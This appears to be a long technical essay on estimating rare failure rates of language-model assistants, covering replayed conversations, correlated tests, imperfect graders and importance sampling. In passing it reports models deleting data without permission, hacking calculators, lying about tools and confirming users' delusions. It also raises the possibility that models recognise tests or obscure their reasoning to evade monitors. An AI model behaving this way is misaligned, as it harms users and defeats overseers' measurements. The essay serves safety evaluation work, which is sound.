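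One later forecast has some support from real use. Replays of internal coding tasks predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored Sol's real work inside the company, it found an increase of similar size.

On the 54,218 matched tasks, however, the monitor flagged fewer of Astra's attempts than Sol's for serious misbehaviour (34 versus 73). A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the flags were independent. OpenAI warns that the result does not directly measure safety outside the company, where people use the agent differently.

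### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't access OpenAI's logs, so OpenAI tested whether they could use public data instead. It replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better.

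Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They found a correlation of 0.65, on a logarithmic scale, between failure rates on WildChat and failure rates in real use, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use, even though no model in the original conversations had done it. A public dataset can therefore reveal a failure specific to a new model.

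WildChat is a poor substitute for current use in other ways. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for six agent-related failures, such as lying about tools. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 they give for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include these six, though the two figures may use different kinds of average.

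Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which graders need to tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 3.6 to 4.0 and roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

The same approach can compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and asked GPT-5.4 to flag behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order. This agreement is weak evidence about failure rates in use, because OpenAI could compare only its own models with real conversations. GPT-5.4 might also judge other OpenAI models leniently, though replacing it with a different OpenAI model barely changed the ranking.

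### Failures too rare to appear

Old conversations can't show how people will use abilities that older models lacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access. Replaying short chats would probably not reveal failures that develop only over long periods of work.

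Even when use stays the same, a replay can only find failures that occur in its sample. OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate its own experiments can detect at about one in 200,000 messages. The limit in the running example, one failure in a million conversations, is at least five times lower, since each conversation has at least one answer. A replay of 200,000 answers has an 18% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in a million answers.

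The operator in the running example has enough traffic to replay several million answers, but a sample of that size would probably miss much rarer failures. The researchers give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which is unlikely to appear in a replay of 1 million. They suggest stratified sampling, but this would not detect a failure that no old conversation could provoke.

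## What changes when test results depend on one another?

The bounds so far treat every test as an independent draw from actual use. Tests that share a prompt, a conversation or a fault in the service are not independent. If one passes, the others probably pass too, so a million such tests can provide as little evidence as a few thousand independent ones.

### Many answers to few prompts

Suppose one in 10,000 user prompts makes an assistant fail in 10% of its answers, and no other prompt causes failures. The failure rate is then 10 per million, ten times the limit in the running example. A tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from the operational profile and samples 1,000 answers to each, a million answers in all. There is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of the failure-causing prompts, so no answer fails. The zero-failure formula would then give an upper bound of 3 per million,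 which is below the true rate. If the sample does include one of those prompts, about 100 answers fail and the estimate is ten times too high. If the tester instead drew a million prompts and sampled one answer to each, about 10 answers would fail, and the chance of seeing no failures would be only 1 in 22,000.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a test score into two parts. For n prompts with K answers each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

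[Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/K]/n,

where E means the average over prompts. The first part comes from differences between prompts and the second from randomness in the answers to each prompt. Extra answers per prompt shrink only the second part.

With one answer per prompt, the differences between prompts account for 10% of the variance in this example. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation, ρ, and it is also the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. Reusing prompts multiplies the variance by the design effect,

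1 + (K − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the total number of answers, nK, divided by the design effect. With 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the design effect is about 101, so the million answers give as much information as about 9,900 independent tests. Even with unlimited answers per prompt, the effective sample size for 1,000 prompts can't exceed n/ρ, or 10,000.

| Prompts × answers to each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Chance of seeing no failures | Upper bound after no failures, however failures are spread |
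|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 × 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 3 per million |
| 100,000 × 10 | 1.9 | 526,000 | 0.15% | 30 per million |
| 10,000 × 100 | 10.9 | 92,000 | 37% | 300 per million |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 101 | 9,900 | 90% | 3,000 per million |

A cautious tester needs the last column, because a test without failures gives no information about ρ. If bad prompts failed every time, ρ would be 1 and each prompt would count as a single test, no matter how many answers the tester sampled.

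The same problem arises when test questions are merely related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

### Splitting a fixed budget

An operator that can take prompts from its own logs should sample one answer to each. Repeated answers make sense when prompts are expensive. If a new prompt costs a and each graded answer costs b, the estimate is most precise for a given budget when

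K = √[(a/b) · (1 − ρ)/ρ].

In the example, K is 30 if a prompt costs $4 to write and each answer costs $0.04. If a prompt and an answer cost the same, K is 3.

Repeats are more useful for comparing two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions, which cancelled out much of the variation in question difficulty. Randomness in the answers was then usually the larger source of error, and averaging several answers to each question reduced it. Wang also criticises researchers who rerun a fixed set of questions and report the spread of the scores as the full uncertainty, because this leaves out the variation between questions.

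Some methods decide during the test which prompts to sample again. *Position* (2025), which argues for basing AI evaluations on a theory of capability, proposes sampling every question a few times and then taking more samples of those with the most variable results. This could miss rare failures. A prompt that fails once in 100 answers has a 90% chance of passing all ten pilot samples, in which case its estimated variation is zero and it gets no more samples. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that, after an average of two samples per prompt, its adaptive method had sampled only 51% of the prompts in one safety benchmark, so the estimates for the other 49% came entirely from the prior.

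Lowering the temperature makes repeated answers to a prompt agree more often, but Miller warns that it can turn random variation among those answers into variation between prompts. It can also change the failure rate. In the example, a bad prompt's most probable answer may well be harmless, so a test at temperature 0 could miss the failures altogether.

### Ninety prompts, a hundred times each

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used repeated sampling to predict failures at deployment scale. Broadwater took five prompts from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Four models each answered the 90 prompts 100 times at temperature 0, and GPT-4o mini graded the 9,000 answers from each model. Broadwater then multiplied each model's failure rate by 100,000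 queries, which predicted 19,504 failures for Google's Gemma 3N E4B and 7,821 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

Multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate gives the expected number of failures even if the failures are dependent, although Broadwater describes this as an approximation that assumes independence. The more serious problem is that the prompts don't represent ordinary use. If requests like these made up one query in 1,000 and no other queries failed, Gemma would produce about 20 failures per 100,000 queries.

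The estimates are also less precise than they would be with 9,000 independent answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for Gemma's failure rate on such prompts would run from 18.7% to 20.3%. If every prompt either always failed or always passed, the effective sample size would be 90 and the interval would run from about 11% to 28%. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because answers at temperature 0 mostly agree. Broadwater acknowledges that correlation would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic, and avoids this problem when comparing temperatures by resampling whole prompts. Broadwater also finds that estimates stabilize after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, but this is only the average for these 90 prompts, and another 90 could have a different average.

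The ranking of the two models is the same under all three of the study's definitions of failure, but the gap varies a lot:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers that don't clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater's main conclusion is that testing each prompt only three times hides such differences. In that shorter test, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 on a scale where 1 is best. Scoring the results from 100 samples per prompt on the same scale gives 0.876 and 0.924. But both tests used the same prompts and temperature, so the number of samples should barely change the average score. Chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this large, so something else, perhaps the grading, must have differed between the tests.

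### Dependence within a conversation

The running example counts a whole conversation as one demand, so dependence between answers within a conversation doesn't affect the bound. The earlier conversion from one failure per million conversations to one per 5 million answers also still holds, because clustering failures in the same conversations can only lower the number of conversations affected.

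Dependence between results matters for predicting how long a session will go without a failure. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) extends HIP-LLM with a hidden Markov model to account for this dependence. The model assumes that a session is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own success rates. The probability of moving to another state before the next task depends only on the current state.

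Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a long series of benchmark reading questions in one continuous conversation and a long series of coding tasks in another. They fitted their statistical model to the first 70% of each series and tested its predictions on the rest. For Claude's reading questions, they chose three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. Each state tended to last for many tasks, because the probability of staying in the same state from one task to the next was at least 94%. The resulting interval for Claude's reliability was much wider than the interval calculated by assuming independent results, and they conclude that ignoring dependence may make assessors overconfident.

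The evidence that real sessions have such states is weak. Using three states instead of one raised the probability that the model gave to Claude's later results by a factor of only 1.24. For Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reading questions, a single state predicted best. Shuffling Claude's reading results, which destroys any pattern over time, widened the interval slightly, from 21.8 to 22.8 percentage points. The interval should have narrowed if dependence had caused its width. In simulated data with no dependence, the hidden Markov model's interval was 14.6 points wide, compared with 2.6 for the independent model. The extra width therefore seems to come mostly from the hidden Markov model's greater flexibility. On simulated data with strong dependence, the hidden Markov model predicted results much better than the independent model, so it may be useful on records of real conversations.

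### Agents that take many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, so small risks add up. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, about 10% of 100-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks will fail. Keeping severe failures to one per million 1,000-step tasks would require a rate of at most about one per billion steps.

Testing the steps separately can miss failures that begin with an earlier mistake. Suppose an agent makes a harmless but unnoticed slip in one step out of 1,000, and every later step has a 1% chance of a severe failure. Tests that start each step from a correct state would find no severe failures, yet about 3.5% of 100-step tasks would end in one. This is another reason to count the whole task as one demand.

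Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on whole tasks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 in which earlier research had found errors. Each agent tried every task five times. In other runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tools fail 20% of the time. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it.

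The study has twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. The measure matters to users because two agents with the same 60% success rate can behave very differently. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks has a 60% chance of solving a randomly chosen task five times in a row, while an agent with an independent 60% chance on every attempt at every task has an 8% chance.

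Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was low for all the models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to rewording. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately, and the most recent ones broke fewer safety rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

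These measures are not designed for rare failures. An assistant that fails once in a million tasks and one that fails once in 10,000 would both score above 0.999 for consistency. Even if an agent broke no rules on the 26 airline tasks, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 11%, because the five runs of each task are not independent. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a few catastrophic actions.

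### Failures with a common cause

The same fault can also affect separate users. For example, an operator might add a faulty instruction to the system prompt, the hidden text that tells the model how to behave in every conversation. Zhao lists other shared causes, including a common set of retrieved documents, cached results and the route requests take through the servers.

The table compares two versions of the running example. In the first, every conversation has a one in a million chance of a severe failure. In the second, the rate is normally half that, but on one day in 200 a faulty system prompt adds 100 failures per million conversations.

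| | Same rate every day | Faulty prompt one day in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Average on a normal day | 10 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 3.2 | 71 |
| Chance of more than 100 failures in a day | practically zero | 0.5% |
| Chance that 3 million tests on one day show none | 5% | 22% |

Both assistants are exactly at the limit, but the second has a day with about 1,000 severe failures roughly twice a year. It is more than four times as likely to pass a test run on a single day, because the test will almost certainly fall on a normal day. Running more conversations that day wouldn't reveal the bad days. To be 95% sure of including at least one bad day, the tester would have to spread the conversations over about 600 days, which is the rule of three applied to days.

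Few developers can wait that long, so limiting the damage is more practical. If the operator first gave each new system prompt to 1% of users, a bad one would cause about 10 severe failures in a day instead of 1,000. That group normally has 0.05 a day, so the problem would be obvious as long as someone was grading those conversations.

Zhao recommends recording the order of conversations, when the system was reset, and any users or service components the conversations shared, so that analysts can detect common causes in test data. An analyst can then resample whole groups of related conversations or model the dependence directly. Zhao thinks none of the available methods is right for every case.

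### Bayesian assessment without independence

An assessor may suspect that tests are dependent without knowing how. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include this doubt in the calculation. They use a model by Klotz with two unknowns, the failure rate q and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n tests without a failure is

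(1 − q) · (1 − (1 − λ)q/(1 − q))^(n − 1).

If λ equals q, the tests are independent and the probability of a clean run reduces to (1 − q)^n. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the one before, so the probability is 1 − q for any n. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

The assessor supplies a prior for q and a probability that the tests are positively correlated, meaning that failures tend to follow failures. As in the earlier conservative method, the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. This prior assigns the probability of positive correlation to systems that exceed the limit and have λ = 1.

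The next table applies this to the running example, using a Beta(1, 1,000,000) prior. Before any testing, this prior gives 63% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million.

| Probability that tests are positively correlated | Confidence after 3 million clean tests | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 94% | 90% | 50% |
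| 5% | 82% | 65% | 17% |

If there is any doubt about whether the tests are independent, confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero. This happens because even good assistants eventually fail if their tests are independent. Over 100 million independent tests, an assistant that fails once in 10 million demands would fail about ten times on average, so if all the tests are clean, perfect correlation becomes the better explanation. A doubt of only 1% keeps confidence just below 95% however many tests the developer runs.

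The "unnecessity" in the title therefore means that an assessor doesn't have to assume independence. Dependence can still be harmful, but ignoring it is safe if the assessor suspects only negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely. Salako and Zhao found that such doubts had no visible effect on confidence after a run without failures. Ignoring dependence is also fairly safe when the doubt about independence is very small and the number of tests is moderate. Their preliminary results suggest that the results with and without assuming independence agree much better if the software might be completely free of faults, but that possibility is hard to argue for in a language model.

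*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to tests with some failures. It shows that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can end up with even less after a long series of tests without a failure. In some cases, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one. For example, an isolated failure rules out λ = 1, since every later test would then have failed too. But each extra failure greatly increases the number of tests needed.

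Assuming that λ could be exactly 1 is probably too pessimistic for language model tests drawn separately at random from the operational profile. Random sampling makes the choice of prompts independent, and starting each conversation afresh keeps earlier ones from influencing it. Neither precaution helps against a flaw that affects the whole test. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy and faulty grading. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would have the same effect as easy tests, and a grader that can't recognise a certain kind of failure will miss it in all 3 million conversations.

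## How far do grading errors limit the rates that can be measured?

The bounds in the earlier sections assume that the grader makes no mistakes. A real grader has a sensitivity, s, which is the share of actual failures it flags, and a false-positive rate, f, which is the share of acceptable outcomes it flags. When failures are rare, even a small f can produce far more false alarms than correctly flagged failures, and the failures the grader misses are not counted.

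### A thousand false alarms per failure

If the true failure rate is q, the share of conversations that the grader flags is

r = s·q + f·(1 − q).

Suppose the assistant in the running example fails exactly at its limit of one per million conversations, and its grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. A million conversations would then produce about one true flag and 1,000 false ones. An assistant that never failed would get about 1,000 flags, and one that failed ten times as often as allowed would get about 1,009. The count has a standard deviation of about 32, which is larger than the differences between these totals, so it can't be used to distinguish the three assistants.

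Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It solves the equation for q:

q = (r − f)/(s − f).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders and include the uncertainty about the grader itself. Written for failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − q)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + q² · s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s − f)²,

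where n is the number of graded conversations, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of known acceptable conversations and known failures used to measure f and s. The table shows how large the error is for 3 million conversations at the limit, even if the operator knows s and f exactly.

| False-positive rate | False flags | True flags | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.7 | 20 per million |
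| 1 in 20,000 | 150 | 2.7 | 4.6 per million |
| 1 in a million | 3 | 2.7 | 0.9 per million |
| 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.6 per million |

In practice the operator also has to estimate f. In the first row, a 1% relative error in f shifts the corrected rate by 11 per million. Measuring f that precisely takes about 10,000 false alarms, so people would have to check about 10 million acceptable conversations.

Real calibration sets are much smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The analysis sensibly redraws both error rates when computing its confidence intervals. But 3 out of 94 is compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.7% to 9%, so a set this small can't help measure failures that occur once in a thousand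 cases.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) deals with graders whose error rates are known only within bounds. If f is between 0.9 and 1.1 per thousand, the flag rate in the running example is consistent with any failure rate from zero to 112 per million.

Lee and colleagues also work out when using a model grader is better than spending the same human effort on labelling test conversations directly. The grader in the running example is better only when the failure rate is above about 0.14%, or 1.4 times the grader's false-positive rate. At a failure rate of one per million, the corrected estimate has over 1,000 times the variance of a simple count of failures in the human-labelled sample. None of the seven model graders they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

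### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the grader to sharpen them. People label a random sample of conversations, and the grader labels both that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is

human failure rate in the sample + λ · (flag rate in the large set − flag rate in the sample).

If the sample happens to contain unusually many flagged conversations, the second term lowers the estimate. The original method sets λ to 1, while a refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to reduce the variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares PPI++ with the Rogan-Gladen correction.

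With the best λ and unlimited grader labels, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and grader labels. If the assistant failed in 5% of conversations, the grader in the running example would cut the variance by 88%, so people could label an eighth as many conversations for the same precision. At one failure per million, it would cut the variance by less than 0.1%. PPI++ does little harm in that case because λ is close to zero, but people would still have to label almost as many conversations as they would without it.

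*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds prediction-powered inference more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, especially with weak graders. Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the human-labelled calibration set has a different failure rate from the test set. When failures are rare, the rates usually do differ, because extra failures are deliberately included in the calibration set. The auditor can correct the bias by weighting each conversation according to its chance of selection, but only if that chance is known.

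The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the failure rate changes, but only if s and f stay the same, and they may not when the assistant changes. Fiedler measured s − f (Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one) on biology questions. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, it was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler shows that reusing one model's error rates for another can lead to a confident conclusion that the better model is worse. An operator therefore needs to check the grader again for each new version of the assistant.

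### Reviewing the flags

A simpler way to deal with false alarms is to have people review every flag. With 3 million conversations and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, they would review about 3,000 flags, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. If they confirm no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/(n·s), where n is the number of conversations and s is the grader's sensitivity, the share of failures it flags. With a sensitivity of 90%, the operator needs 3.3 million conversations instead of 3 million to get a bound of one per million. With a sensitivity of 22%, 3 million conversations give a bound of 4.5 per million.

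The lower figure comes from *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), which studied the automatic quality check of a Singapore coffee brand's ordering assistant, using generated conversations that people then read in full. In one batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 defects. When a check flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an estimate of zero or less, however many failures there are.

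The grading model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check that decided whether a conversation passed ignored these notes and responded only to missing replies and a few fixed rules. The missed failures were therefore not mainly caused by the grading model failing to notice problems. This result is weak evidence about how well models recognise failures, but it is a good reason to measure the sensitivity of the whole grading pipeline, including the steps that follow the grader's verdicts.

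The operator can estimate the pipeline's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, by running it on known failures. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets its limit, the operator could split the allowed 5% chance of error equally between the claim about the grader and the claim about the assistant. The pipeline would then have to flag all of 36 known failures to show a sensitivity of at least 90%, and the assistant would have to complete 4.1 million tests without a confirmed failure.

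Testing the grader on 36 failures is feasible, but they have to be typical of the failures that occur in use. An assistant at the limit of one failure per million conversations produces about 36 in 36 million conversations, and finding them without the grader is the problem the grader was meant to solve. Operators can instead use failures from red teams, user complaints or older versions. I expect these to be more obvious than the average failure, which would make the grader seem more accurate than it is.

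### Auditing the unflagged conversations

Alternatively, people can read a random sample of the conversations that the grader passed. If they find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate among all the conversations it passed.

| Upper bound on missed failures | Unflagged conversations to read | Working time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
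| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 500 years |

Small audits are worth doing, because a single severe failure among 3,000 unflagged conversations would suggest that the grader is missing hundreds per million. But showing that the assistant meets its limit takes an audit as large as a test graded entirely by people. If the operator reserves half the limit for missed failures, people have to read 6 million unflagged conversations. Starting with the conversations that the grader rated most suspicious will find missed failures sooner, but it barely reduces the total, because the conversations rated safest make up most of the traffic and their failure rate still has to be bounded separately.

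Human readers also miss failures. Two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators independently read the same 80 conversations and together found 15 genuine defects, but one annotator missed at least six of these. If readers catch only 60% of failures, every number in the table has to rise by two thirds.

### Published rates from real use

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of distress:

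| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These rates measure how often sensitive situations occur, not how often the model fails. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially and that even an accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It doesn't report its detector's sensitivity or false-positive rate. If the 0.01% is an uncorrected flag rate, a false-positive rate of 0.01% could account for all of it. If the detector instead raises no false alarms but misses half the cases, the true share is 0.02%.

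OpenAI also reports that an update reduced undesirable responses in challenging mental-health conversations by 65%. Grading errors affect comparisons like this less, because the share of real failures that the grader catches cancels out if it stays constant. False alarms can still distort the result: if flags fell from 100 to 35 and 20 were false each time, real failures fell from 80 to 15, or by 81%.

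Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe "reality distortion potential", such as confirming a user's delusions, in 0.076% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 7.35%. A separate check found that Haiku had dropped about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion.

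Sharma and colleagues compared Opus with human labels on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. The 96% figure counts confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement, but the 0.076% rate depends on that distinction. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce the entire 0.076%. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out that error rate, and the published confidence intervals cover only sampling error.

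The newer rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* count failures by the model itself. For GPT-5.4 in real use, the self-harm rate is 3.7 failures per 100,000 answers. The researchers describe their graders as validated but possibly imperfect, and publish no error rates. The self-harm rate corresponds to about 26 flags in 700,000 answers, so even if every flag was wrong, the grader's false-positive rate for self-harm was at most about one in 20,000. There is no similar limit on the number of failures the grader missed.

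### Failures that leave no visible sign

A grader trained on similar data to the assistant may make the same factual errors, such as passing a dangerous dose every time the assistant recommends it. Suppose half of the assistant's severe failures are slips, which the grader catches 95% of the time, and half are shared errors, which it catches 5% of the time, so its overall sensitivity is 50%. After 3 million tests with no flagged failures, an operator who had measured sensitivity only on slips would report an upper bound on the severe failure rate of 1.05 per million, when the correct bound is 2 per million.

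A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. Zhao points out that agreement between graders can't reveal a bias they share, and calls for reference cases that people have audited. However, a grader's poor results on a related model's answers don't prove that the two share blind spots. In Fiedler's biology test, the Gemma grader did worse on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's, but so did Mistral Large, a grader from another company (0.09 against 0.38). On mathematics, the Gemma grader did about equally well on both models' answers. Giving the grader information that the assistant lacked, such as a medical reference work, may help more. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest showing it the actual contents of the customer's order after each turn.

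Some failures, such as knowingly misleading a user, are visible only in the model's hidden reasoning. In its work on replay forecasts, OpenAI warns that future models may skip steps in their reasoning or learn to obscure their intent. The flag rate would then fall, which would look like an improvement.

Other failures become clear only later. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably a lower bound, because people who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to say so. OpenAI says recognising risks that emerge over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signals can be spread across many ordinary messages.

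Auditors reading the same transcript have the same problem. An operator can avoid part of it by defining a failure as something visible in the conversation, such as the model stating a dangerous dose, whether or not anyone takes it. To measure the harm itself, the operator would have to contact a random sample of users afterwards. Showing that harm occurs in at most one in a million conversations would take about 3 million replies, and the people worst affected might be the least likely to answer.

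## Can rare failures be measured without waiting for them to occur?

Plain sampling needs about 100 million conversations to measure a failure rate of one in a million to within 10%. Language models allow a shortcut that most software doesn't, because a tester who has a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can calculate the probability that it would write any given text, even one it has never written. The tester can therefore collect failures from a less safe version of the model and calculate how often the deployed version would write the same things.

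### Importance sampling for text

For a fixed prompt x, let D(y) be the probability that the deployed model answers with the text y. It is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given the tokens before it. Let F(y) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. The per-prompt failure probability is then

p(x) = Σ D(y) · F(y), summed over all answers y.

Now let A(y) be the probability that an altered model gives the same answer. Multiplying and dividing by A(y) changes nothing:

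p(x) = Σ A(y) · [D(y)/A(y)] · F(y).

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the altered model. To estimate it by importance sampling, the tester draws k answers from that model, gives each failing answer the weight w(y) = D(y)/A(y) and every other answer zero, and averages these weights. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test is the true rate, as long as the altered model can produce every failing answer that the deployed model can.

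Suppose the deployed model fails once in a million answers, the altered model fails 10% of the time, and all failing answers have equal weight. Each weight is then one in 100,000. A thousand samples from the altered model contain about 100 failures, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so the estimate has a relative error of about 9.5%. Plain sampling would need 111 million answers to reach the same relative error.

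Real weights are not equal. If the altered model fails at rate a, the squared relative error of the estimate is

[(1 + c²)/a − 1]/k,

where c is the standard deviation of the failing answers' weights divided by their mean. Each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small disagreements between the two models compound. Suppose the ratio varies by about 10% from token to token, independently. The logarithm of the weight then has a variance of about 0.01 per token, and for an answer of L tokens 1 + c² is roughly e^(0.01·L). The table applies this to the example.

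| Length of failing answers | Samples for a relative error of 9.5% | Saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, equal weights | 1,000 | 111,000 times |
| 100 tokens | 2,900 | 38,000 times |
| 500 tokens | 165,000 | 670 times |
| 1,000 tokens | 24 million | 4.5 times |
| 1,200 tokens | 181 million | none (plain sampling is better) |

The commercial assistants' replies in the ShareChat collection averaged 1,115 tokens, long enough to leave almost no saving. Too small a sample also tends to underestimate the failure rate, because most of the total comes from a few very heavily weighted replies that the sample usually misses. With 1,000-token replies, the estimate from a test of 1,000 samples would typically be about a third of the true rate.

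### Ten to twenty times fewer samples

Angell and colleagues tried importance sampling on the five small open models and 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. They altered each model's internal activations so that it refused less often. A stronger alteration produces more failures but makes the importance weights more uneven, so they used about a tenth of the requests to choose each model's settings.

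They also kept the altered model close to the original, either by mixing the two models' probabilities at every token or by letting the altered model write only the beginning of an answer and having the original finish it. With the second method, the two probabilities are identical after the switch, so the rest of the answer doesn't add to the spread of the weights, however long it is. This method should work well when the first few words largely decide whether an answer fails, as they often do when the alternative is a refusal. It would help less with a mistake in the middle of a long explanation.

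For each request, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 altered samples with the failure rate in 10,000 ordinary ones. The two figures mostly agreed, and the team reports that its method was 10 to 20 times more efficient. They also tested two of the models on harmless but leading questions, 20 designed to invite flattery and 20 to invite made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer failure.

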